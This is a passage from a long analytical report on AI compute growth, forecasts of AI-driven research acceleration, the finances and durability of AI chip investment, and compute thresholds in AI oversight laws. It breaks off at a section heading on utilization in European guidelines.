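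How much a slowdown in compute growth would matter depends on whether better methods also require more compute. Suppose time horizons now double every four months, compute grows 4-fold a year, and half of the progress comes directly from that growth. The table shows what would happen if compute growth fell to 2-fold a year.

| Scenario | Doubling time | Growth in time horizon over two years |
|---|---|---|
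| Compute keeps growing 4-fold a year | 4 months | 64-fold |
| Compute grows 2-fold, methods improve as before | 5.3 months | 23-fold |
| Compute grows 2-fold, methods improve half as fast | 8 months | 8-fold |

The only difference between the last two rows is whether researchers can keep finding better methods without ever larger experiments, and it changes the result by almost a factor of three. That question is unsettled, so even a forecaster who knew exactly how many chips every developer would have in 2028 would have to guess at the answer.

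### Which came first in early 2026

Demand for AI rose sharply in the first months of 2026, and the dates suggest that better coding agents caused it. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025 with a time horizon of about two hours, and Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24 with a time horizon of nearly five hours. The margin of error for Opus 4.5 is wide, from under two hours to over 20, but Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out within a few weeks of it and set or approached records on the ECI.

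Afterwards, Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and one-year H100 rents began to climb steeply in February. On April 2, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that usage was growing faster than the cost of compute was falling, and that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet full demand. On the same day, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". Parekh reports that at Anthropic's developer conference that spring, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed the company's need for more computing power to its rapid growth.

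Someone who relied on GPU rents or revenue to detect the better agents would have noticed them two or three months late. This is a single episode, and other things, such as new features in the agents' software, may have contributed to the surge. But it is hard to argue that the surge led to the better agents, because developers trained the November models on chips they had secured well before it.

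Token counts can be misleading as well as late. In October 2025, commentators were discussing the slowdown in Google's token growth. A month later, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the highest-scoring model on the ECI that year. The slowdown was no guide to the coming release because token counts measure the use of models that are already deployed.

Demand affects later capability because the revenue it generates pays for compute. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of that acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth would speed up even if each company's growth rate stayed the same.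 In April 2026, Anthropic signed contracts for several gigawatts of capacity, which will come online over several years. The exception was Colossus 1, which Anthropic could rent quickly because it already existed.

A surge in use therefore reflects the capability of models already released, but it is an early sign of how much compute developers will have one to three years later. Forecasting what they will be able to do with that compute is a separate problem.

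### AI use inside the labs

AI use by a lab's researchers bears more directly on its next model than customers' use does. In October 2026, Epoch AI found, using OpenAI's September report, that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month, valued at the prices customers pay. By mid-August, the median researcher was using over $600 worth a day, and the top tenth over $7,000 each. For every eight-hour day a person worked in the research organization, agents worked the equivalent of 3.1 days. Before June, agents had worked less than people did.

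OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 18, 2026) put the median researcher at $2,400 a day. That is two doublings in roughly two months, which fits Epoch AI's trend. The trend can't last, since another year of it would bring the median to almost $10 million a day. It shows how quickly people take up a new tool, but is weak evidence of how quickly the tool improves.

The steepest part of the rise began in late July. The programmer Willison (2026) guesses that OpenAI's staff got access then to the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, capability improved before use increased here too. Internal use would still have been a leading indicator of sorts, because it rose before the public could use the model. But OpenAI did not publish the chart until September 6, after the model's release. Such a figure is useful for forecasting only if the company publishes it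 promptly.

Spending at list prices also misstates the work done when researchers switch between models with different prices. OpenAI's success rates are more informative. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the rate in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models. In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

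Research activity can grow faster than research progress. OpenAI's active experimenters ran more experiments each in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown a lot. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell criticizes models in which doubling the number of researchers, human or artificial, always speeds up progress by the same proportion. He argues that there are limits to how far one can divide research into parts, coordinate the work and combine the results. If he is right, going from 3 agent-days per human day to 30 could add much less than one would expect from a tenfold increase.

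### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence of 2026 on whether AI speeds up AI research came from inside Anthropic. METR's staff worked with the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

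Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the speed-up is only 1.4 times. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

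METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

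Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that training compute is the wrong thing to rule out. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. He uses a formula proposed by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

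If AI doubles the effective amount of research labor and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. If the company also doubles its R&D compute, progress speeds up by a factor of 2 in total. On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55% of that combined speedup. Since 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, this is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI accounts for less than half.

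Public spending figures give his argument some support. Anthropic reportedly spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026, expected to spend $6 billion in the second, and spent nearly $10 billion in the third. Spending therefore more than tripled in half a year, whereas Anthropic's long-run trend of 4-fold growth a year would have given a doubling. The comparison is very rough because much of the money paid for serving customers and the figures may not cover exactly the same costs. One could also argue that AI led to the additional experiments, since Anthropic would have had less use for them without it. The distinction still matters for forecasting, because if compute caused half of the acceleration, the acceleration should fade when compute growth slows.

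Data on research compute also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is crossed when capabilities advance, or look set to advance, twice as fast as before AI contributed much to research, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than more compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment, thought Anthropic's Risk Report showed that the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious and considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had passed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outsider would need to know how much compute went to research each quarter to decide such a question, and no developer publishes that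 figure.

### Forecasts from November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has gradually changed the evidence it uses. Its original model relied on METR's time horizons. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues made their forecasts for automated coding more than a year earlier, mainly because horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months rather than every 5.5, as they had thought. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a developer's engineers. The update extrapolates the uplift minus one. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast and the excess of 0.5 doubles every six months, the uplift reaches 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after a year and a half.

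Then METR published its assessment, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call the biggest single reason for their new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, the most bullish of them had given even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

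One forecast starts from an estimate that AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which matches 80% of METR's acceleration (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). It then uses several methods to derive a date from that estimate.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the trend in AI's research taste (its judgment about what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that researchers report themselves | Mid-2028 |
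| Extending the share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the gain in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on the same few facts about Anthropic. The date in the last row also comes from a small and unusual set of simulations. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026, so keeping only the simulations that match that speed-up discards nearly all of them. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved back. They say that their model was wrong and that they aren't sure why.

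The factor of 1.7 is the weak point. It falls to 1.4 if AI's share of the acceleration is 44%, as in the calculation from Tadepalli's formula, and to 1.3 if one keeps METR's 80% but uses the estimate for all developers. Either factor would still be remarkable and mean that AI is speeding up its own development, but it would rule out far fewer of the model's slower simulations.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay that predates METR's assessment, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They think the speed at which people and organizations change limits AI's effects more than capability does. They also warn that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how useful AI is in real work, because the tasks that are easiest to score are the least like what professionals do.

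METR's data don't settle which of the two views is right, because they mostly cover well-specified tasks. The pace of improvement on those tasks could double while agents improve much more slowly at choosing research directions or running a company. OpenAI's success rates don't divide neatly between well-specified and open-ended work either. Its agents did worst at writing code for serving models, which is difficult but easier to check than a research strategy. The better test over the next year will be whether agents start to succeed at long research projects without people stepping in, which utilization rates, token counts and rents won't measure.

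## What the signals say about the durability of investment

An investment in AI chips is durable if the chips earn back their cost before they wear out or newer chips make them obsolete. This can happen even if AI progress disappoints. Chips can also lose money while models keep improving, for example if competition pushes rental prices below what the owners need to recover their costs.

The relevant measure for investors is billed utilization, which counts paid hours. A customer who reserves a GPU at $4 an hour owes $4 whether its software reaches an MFU of 11% or 40%. In April 2026, for example, xAI's new president was complaining about how little training the company's chips did, but by the summer Anthropic was paying more than $1 billion a month to rent a large part of them.

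MFU matters to the investor indirectly, since a customer who gets more work out of each rented hour can afford a higher rent. Companies that use their own chips have no rental bill, so they have to estimate what the hours would have cost to rent, or how much revenue the chips helped to earn.

### The break-even rent

Over a chip's life, its owner breaks even if the average rent per hour is

**break-even rent = (yearly capital charge + yearly running cost) / (8,760 × billed utilization)**

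The capital charge is the yearly payment that would repay the purchase price, with interest, by the end of the chip's life. Running costs are mainly electricity, maintenance and staff, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.

According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical 1-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion upfront and $0.9 billion a year to run. The underlying cost model, which assumes Nvidia GB200s, gives a total yearly cost, including the capital charge, of about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Those two figures fit a fixed $2.5 billion a year plus $31.5 billion divided by the equipment's life in years, which gives about $7.8 billion for a six-year life.

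A rack of 72 such GPUs draws roughly 130 kilowatts, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Allowing some power for network switches, 1 gigawatt is enough for about 500,000 GPUs. Each GPU then costs $26,000 a year with a three-year life and $15,600 with a six-year life, and the formula gives these break-even rents per hour:

| Billed utilization | Three-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
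| 50% | $5.94 | $3.56 |
| 70% | $4.24 | $2.54 |
| 95% | $3.12 | $1.87 |

An owner who plans for six years at 95% but gets three years at 50% needs more than three times the expected rent.

Short-term rents for the B200, a chip of the same generation, were $6.62 or $8.92 in early December 2026, depending on the index. Both are above every figure in the table. However, most chips are rented on longer contracts at lower rates, and the table uses a hyperscaler's costs. A neocloud usually pays more interest and also has to find customers. Building costs are uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* uses $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which would raise the break-even rent for six years at 70% from $2.54 to about $2.90.

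The formula gives an average over the chip's whole life. Rents normally fall as a chip ages, so an owner has to earn more than the average in the early years. How much more depends on how long the chip stays useful.

### The dispute over chip lifetimes

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, accused hyperscalers of exaggerating how long their chips last. *Tech investor Michael Burry alleges accounting irregularities at hyperscalers* reports that he called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era".

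His accusation concerns depreciation. A company that buys chips spreads their price over the years it expects to use them, subtracting part of it from each year's profit. If it buys $12 billion of chips, it subtracts $4 billion a year over three years or $2 billion a year over six. Assuming six years instead of three raises profit by $2 billion in each of the first three years, although the company has spent the same cash.

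Burry argued that companies were lengthening these lifetimes just as they bought more equipment from Nvidia, which replaces its products every two to three years. According to The Deep Dive's *Michael Burry Flags Big Tech’s Depreciation Tweaks Could Overstate Earnings*, he expected the largest effects at Oracle and Meta, which would be overstating earnings by 26.9% and 20.8% respectively by 2028. Friedman, in *Buy the Rumor; Sell the News*, estimates that if $600 billion of GPUs last three years instead of six, the industry is understating depreciation by $50 billion to $60 billion a year. Spreading the cost evenly over each lifetime gives a difference of $100 billion a year once all those chips are in use, so his estimate is, if anything, cautious.

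Companies make different accounting assumptions about how long their servers will last. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Alphabet generally assumes six years for servers and networking equipment. Meta lengthened its assumption for some servers in January 2025. At about the same time, Amazon shortened its assumption for some servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so fast.

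Once its owner has paid for a chip, it is worth running, even after Nvidia releases a newer one, as long as the rent exceeds the running cost, which is only about $0.20 per GPU-hour in Epoch AI's model. A shortage of electricity can end the chip's useful life sooner. Suppose a new chip rents for $6 an hour and uses as much power as two old ones that rent for $1 each. An operator with no spare power gives up $6 an hour to keep earning $2, so it will replace the old chips as soon as it can get new ones.

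Rental prices in 2026 contradict the strongest version of Burry's claim. Even the A100, a design from 2020, became more expensive to rent, so customers still want chips that are two generations old. But many of the A100s in use are several years newer than the design, and a chip can still find customers in its sixth year without having earned back its cost. Burry's argument also covers the much larger number of chips that companies are buying now, and those installed in late 2026 won't be six years old until late 2032.

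### What old chips are worth after a shortage

A chip's terminal value is what it can still earn, or sell for, after its first contract ends. If customers can get as many new chips as they want, they won't pay more for an old chip than for the same work on a new one:

highest rent for an old chip ≈ rent for a new chip × (old chip's output / new chip's output)

Suppose the new chip does five times as much work per hour as the old one. If the new chip rents for $2.54 an hour, the break-even rent at 70% utilization and a six-year life, the old chip can rent for at most $0.51. After $0.20 of running costs, its owner keeps $0.31. If a shortage raises the new chip's rent to $8, the old chip can rent for up to $1.60 and its owner keeps $1.40, over four times as much.

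High rents for old chips in 2026 can't settle the dispute over chip lifetimes, because they reflect what an old chip is worth while new ones are scarce. An old chip's value in 2031 depends on how many new chips the industry has built by then and how much work there is for them.

A long contract can make terminal value less important. In August, Ornn estimated that the hourly price of a B200 on a three-year contract was 69.1% of the one-month price. Applying that ratio to Ornn's early September price of $6.38 gives $4.41 an hour. At 95% utilization, the chip would bring in about $110,000 over three years. The chip and its share of the building cost $76,000 upfront, and running it for three years costs another $5,400. The owner would recover the outlay during the first contract, with about $29,000 left for interest and profit.

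At the $3.68 rent that SemiAnalysis' index showed in April, the same kind of contract would bring in about $63,500, leaving the owner $18,000 short before interest. Owners who signed contracts before rents rose, or who build after rents come down, are therefore the most exposed to a fall in the value of old chips.

### Contracts that pay for idle chips

Billed utilization can overstate demand, because customers may pay for chips they don't need. Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer owes a minimum amount however little it uses. Anthropic's IPO prospectus describes several such contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the minimum Anthropic owes at $44.9 billion to Microsoft, $110 billion to Amazon and $121.3 billion to Google.

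These agreements run into the 2030s. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can end them only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem, though it can also cancel some Microsoft capacity if that capacity never arrives. If Anthropic needed only half of what it had reserved, the three cloud companies could still report full billed utilization and growing revenue. Outsiders would probably notice the problem first in Anthropic's losses, or in attempts to sublet chips.

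Prepayments similarly separate cash from use. *Revenue Backlog vs RPO* (Sean, 2026) reports that CoreWeave had $132.5 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of September 2026. That total included $10.0 billion of deferred revenue, which is money CoreWeave had billed or received for services it hadn't yet provided. It can report this money as revenue over the following years even if customers stop signing new contracts.

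Suppliers also finance their customers. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement from March and may provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets certain conditions. Amazon bought $5 billion and may add $15 billion, in steps that depend on how much computing capacity is in place. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom finances Anthropic's chip rent with $42 billion of notes. The 9% interest compounds, so each $1 billion of rent becomes about $1.54 billion of debt after five years.

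If a supplier lends a customer $10 billion and the customer spends it on the supplier's chips, the supplier's sales and the chips' billed utilization both rise before anyone outside the two companies has paid for anything. Such deals may still be sound. A supplier may have good reasons to believe in its customer, and Anthropic has a lot of revenue of its own.

### What lenders charge for the risk

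Epoch AI's August 2026 study of Anthropic's financing reports the interest rates lenders demand, a signal that utilization can't provide. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy more than 1 gigawatt of Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest protected part, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest. The unprotected $4.5 billion is last in line for repayment and pays 8.5%.

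The difference of 2.75 percentage points gives a rough idea of the risk that investors see. If the unprotected lenders expected to lose everything in a default, the difference would compensate them for a 2.75% chance of default each year. If they expected to recover half, it would compensate them for a 5.5% chance. Lenders also want a reward for bearing uncertainty, so they probably think default is less likely than these figures imply, but still a real possibility.

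The TPUs serve as collateral, but Anthropic would be most likely to stop paying if demand for AI had collapsed, when few buyers would want used TPUs. Broadcom's promise protects the senior lenders by moving the loss to Broadcom, whose own sales would be falling at the same time. Google has made similar promises for much of the $15.2 billion that five projects borrowed to build data centers for Anthropic.

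### The Colossus rentals

SpaceX's contracts combine high rents with short commitments. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that the deal with Anthropic was originally worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Measured AI estimates that the deal covers about 325,000 GPUs, a mix of older and newer chips, which works out to $5.27 per GPU-hour. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs from October 2026 to June 2029, or $11.46 per GPU-hour.

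Google's payments to SpaceX would total $30.4 billion, but after December 31, 2026, either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice. If SpaceX delivered on time, only the first six months are firm, worth $5.5 billion or 18% of the total. Anthropic has since expanded its deals to as much as $120.5 billion, with monthly payments of about $3.1 billion once all the chips are available. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), one agreement could end by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. Even if Anthropic paid the full monthly rate from October through May, it would pay $25 billion, about a fifth of the maximum.

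A forecast that used the headline amounts would greatly overstate the revenue SpaceX can count on. But the short commitment may be a good deal for SpaceX. Google pays about $50,000 per GPU over six months, two-thirds of the $76,000 cost of a GPU and its share of a typical data center. SpaceX would recover nearly all of that cost in nine or ten months.

### Dependence on a few customers

The safety of a large backlog depends on the customers behind it, and there are few of them. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that one customer provided 30% of CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and another provided 33% of revenue at Nebius, also a neocloud. SpaceX got 34.5% of its revenue from its largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

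Suppose a provider bills 95% of its hours, and a customer that accounts for 30% of those billed hours leaves. Billed utilization falls to 66.5%, and the break-even rent for chips with a six-year life rises 43%, from $1.87 to $2.68. The provider would have to charge its remaining customers this higher rent to break even, just when it has idle chips to fill and the departed customer's demand may no longer be supporting market rents.

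The dependence goes both ways. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, notes that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. Investors treat the whole group as connected. On October 8, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, when investors had been hearing a figure of about $70 billion. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day and Oracle's fell 6%, according to the same report by Cape Fear Advisors. The gap arose mostly because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in its revenue and OpenAI doesn't, so investors had scaled OpenAI's figure up to compare the two.

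### Spending, revenue and backlogs

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows analysts expecting about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and similar amounts each year until 2030.

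The companies used to pay for this easily from their own earnings. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, it was negative for all but Microsoft. Epoch AI had predicted this in June by extending trends for the four companies and Oracle. Capital expenditure was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%, so spending would exceed operating cash flow from around the third quarter. If spending keeps outgrowing cash flow, the hyperscalers will depend more on savings, loans and new shares. They remain profitable, partly because depreciation spreads the cost of their investment over later years.

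Cape Fear Advisors puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion, or $68 billion annualized. With OpenAI's $50 billion, the two largest AI developers take in about $118 billion a year, which is 16% of this year's capital expenditure. Skeptics often use ratios like this. Dubach, in *AI Capex Arms Race*, calculated early in 2026 that direct AI revenue covered about 15% of AI capital expenditure.

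This comparison is too harsh, because it sets one year of revenue against equipment that lasts several. In Epoch AI's cost model, each dollar of upfront spending requires about 21 cents a year over a six-year life or 34 cents over a three-year life, including running costs. If all $730 billion of this year's spending went into such data centers, they would need to bring in $150 billion or $250 billion a year. The two developers' revenue wouldn't cover either amount, especially since Anthropic spent only 58 cents of each dollar on compute in the third quarter. But hyperscalers also earn money from other cloud customers, advertising and their own AI products, and some of the spending is on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI.

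The calculation also covers only one year of building. Spending another $1.1 trillion in 2027 would require $230 billion to $380 billion more revenue each year, on top of what the industry needs for 2026 and earlier years. Even steady capital expenditure therefore requires rising revenue until the oldest chips are retired.

Backlogs are much smaller closer to the final customer, so they secure less of that revenue than they seem to. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's obligations fall due in the year after September 2026, slightly more than its annualized revenue. A slightly earlier version of the company's filing gave a total of $895.4 billion, of which about $213.8 billion was conditional or cancellable. As of June, Anthropic's customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases,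 according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Around 80% of its revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can leave with little or no notice.

Adding up backlogs across companies also counts the same demand repeatedly. A bank that pays for Claude helps Anthropic pay Google, which has $924 billion of purchase commitments to suppliers. If the bank cancels, Anthropic's commitments to Google and Google's to its suppliers both become slightly less secure, but at first no backlog will change except perhaps Anthropic's.

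### The telecom boom

The usual comparison is with the late 1990s, when telecommunications companies laid far more optical fiber than they could use. Many people justified the spending with a claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, which is 12.5-fold growth per year. The claim came largely from WorldCom, which owned one of the biggest internet networks, and the US Department of Commerce repeated it in 1998.

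Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs checked the claim that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days against whatever traffic data they could collect from network operators. They found that traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996 but had since roughly doubled each year. Over four years, doubling annually multiplies traffic by 16, while doubling every 100 days multiplies it by about 25,000, so companies that planned for the faster rate were bound to build too much.

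In 2002, the research firm TeleGeography estimated that under 3% of the installed fiber was in use. The figure somewhat exaggerates the waste, because digging a trench costs far more than the fiber itself, so companies sensibly laid many spare strands at once. But equipment makers were also learning to send more wavelengths of light through each strand, so capacity grew even where no one laid new fiber.

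Internet traffic kept growing quickly after the telecom crash, but WorldCom and many other companies went bankrupt anyway. Investors can lose their money even while use grows every year, so a rising token count doesn't prove that AI investment is sound. Token volume has to grow as fast as data center owners assumed when they built, and at a price that covers their costs.

The telecom boom has other parallels with AI. The 100-day claim was roughly true for a short time, and the mistake was to extrapolate from it. Google's token count grew 49-fold in one year and less than sevenfold in the next. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers the money to buy their products. Better software and hardware now increase the number of tokens per chip, much as new wavelengths increased the capacity of fiber. Outsiders are worse off than Odlyzko was, though, because they can't independently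 measure how many tokens a company processes.

The biggest difference between the telecom and AI buildouts is how much of the capacity is in use. Most of the fiber was unused from the day it was laid, whereas cloud companies in 2026 were turning customers away and rental prices were rising. Today's largest builders are also profitable companies with other businesses, while many telecom companies relied on debt. However, the hyperscalers' shrinking free cash flow is narrowing this second difference.

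The assets also age differently. Unlit fiber could still serve customers after ten years. An unused AI chip loses most of its value in that time, so a glut of chips would end sooner but leave investors with less. The buildings and power connections would last longer. Epoch AI estimates a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, of which $14 billion, or about a third, is for buildings, power connections and other costs besides computing equipment.

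### The case for each side

Optimists can point to Anthropic, which bought compute well ahead of demand. In the first half of 2025, its spending on compute and infrastructure was about twice its revenue. A year later it was 55% of revenue, which had grown 14-fold. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all report strong demand for their clouds. Azure grew 48% in the third quarter, and Microsoft's chief financial officer said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Investors also lent billions of dollars against Anthropic's payments without a guarantee from a supplier. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's chief executive said in late 2025 that the company plans its commitments around a pessimistic scenario that growth should exceed nine times out of ten.

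Skeptics can answer that Anthropic's latest figures are less reassuring. In the third quarter, it spent 58 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second. Its quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion, after rising by $6.8 billion the quarter before. Meanwhile, suppliers are preparing for several more years of rapid growth. The Next Web (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the five largest hyperscalers' capital expenditure should rise by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, and their cash flow by only about $340 billion. If demand grows more slowly in 2028 than suppliers are preparing for, new chips would arrive just as many of today's contracts expire, and rents would fall for new and old chips alike.

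Anthropic explains the third quarter by saying that it bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term capacity. That is a plausible result of growing faster than planned, and it would be strange in a company with too little demand. On the whole, the evidence of 2026 favors the optimists for chips already rented out at 2026 prices. It supports much weaker conclusions about the trillion dollars of spending planned for 2027, because the chips it buys will compete in market conditions that are still unknown.

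Several observations over the next two years would help to decide between the two views.

| What to watch | Investment looks durable if | Investment looks fragile if |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus contracts, once customers can give notice in early 2027 | Customers stay, or SpaceX quickly rents the chips to others at similar prices | The chips stand empty or rent for far less |
| Rents for H100s and B200s after Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in large numbers | They stay well above running costs, with high occupancy | They fall toward running costs |
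| Anthropic's compute cost per dollar of revenue | It falls back below 48 cents | It keeps rising while revenue growth slows |
| Customers' commitments to AI developers | They grow faster than the developers' own commitments | Developers' obligations grow and customers still won't commit |
| Interest on debt without a supplier's guarantee | It falls closer to the rate on guaranteed debt | It rises well above 8.5%, or lenders withdraw |
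| Server lifetimes in company accounts | Companies keep them and old servers still earn money | Companies shorten them or write off chips early |

The first row will probably provide the earliest evidence, but Anthropic leaving Colossus would be ambiguous by itself. The company says it intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available, so it could leave while its total use of chips is still growing. What happens to the chips it vacates would be more informative than its departure.

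## Utilization data in compute-based oversight

Compute-based oversight uses the computing power behind an AI model to decide which developers must follow safety rules and to check whether they do. Chips suit this purpose because they are easier to count than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data or code without leaving a trace, but a large training run needs thousands of expensive machines in buildings that are hard to hide. Five companies own over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count, so a regulator who can get records from a few dozen firms can cover most of it.

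Rules can apply to a model's training compute, a data center or a cloud company's customers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used all three. Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Owners had to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers. The order also told the Commerce Department to propose requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

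Utilization matters for rules based on training compute, but not for rules based on a cluster's peak speed, which follows from the number and type of its chips. Training compute also depends on how heavily the chips were used, so estimating it from a chip count requires a utilization figure.

### The thresholds in December 2026

The EU and California have compute thresholds in force, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027.

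| Law | Threshold, in operations | What counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" models | More than 10^25 | All compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | The original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes | In force since January 2026 |
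| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | As in California | Not yet in force |

In the EU, a developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, manage the model's risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

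California's definition also requires that the model be general in purpose and trained on broad data (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York originally planned its own test, which combined 10^26 operations with a training cost of over $100 million, but the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The laws still differ on some points, including the deadline for developers to disclose an incident, which will be 72 hours in New York and is 15 days in California (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

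The penalties differ far more than the thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists maximum penalties of $1 million per violation in California and, in New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that earned $68 billion in a year, Anthropic's current rate, could face an EU fine of about $2 billion. An error in a compute estimate could therefore cost much more in Europe, where the threshold is also ten times lower.

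### The utilization term in the European guidelines

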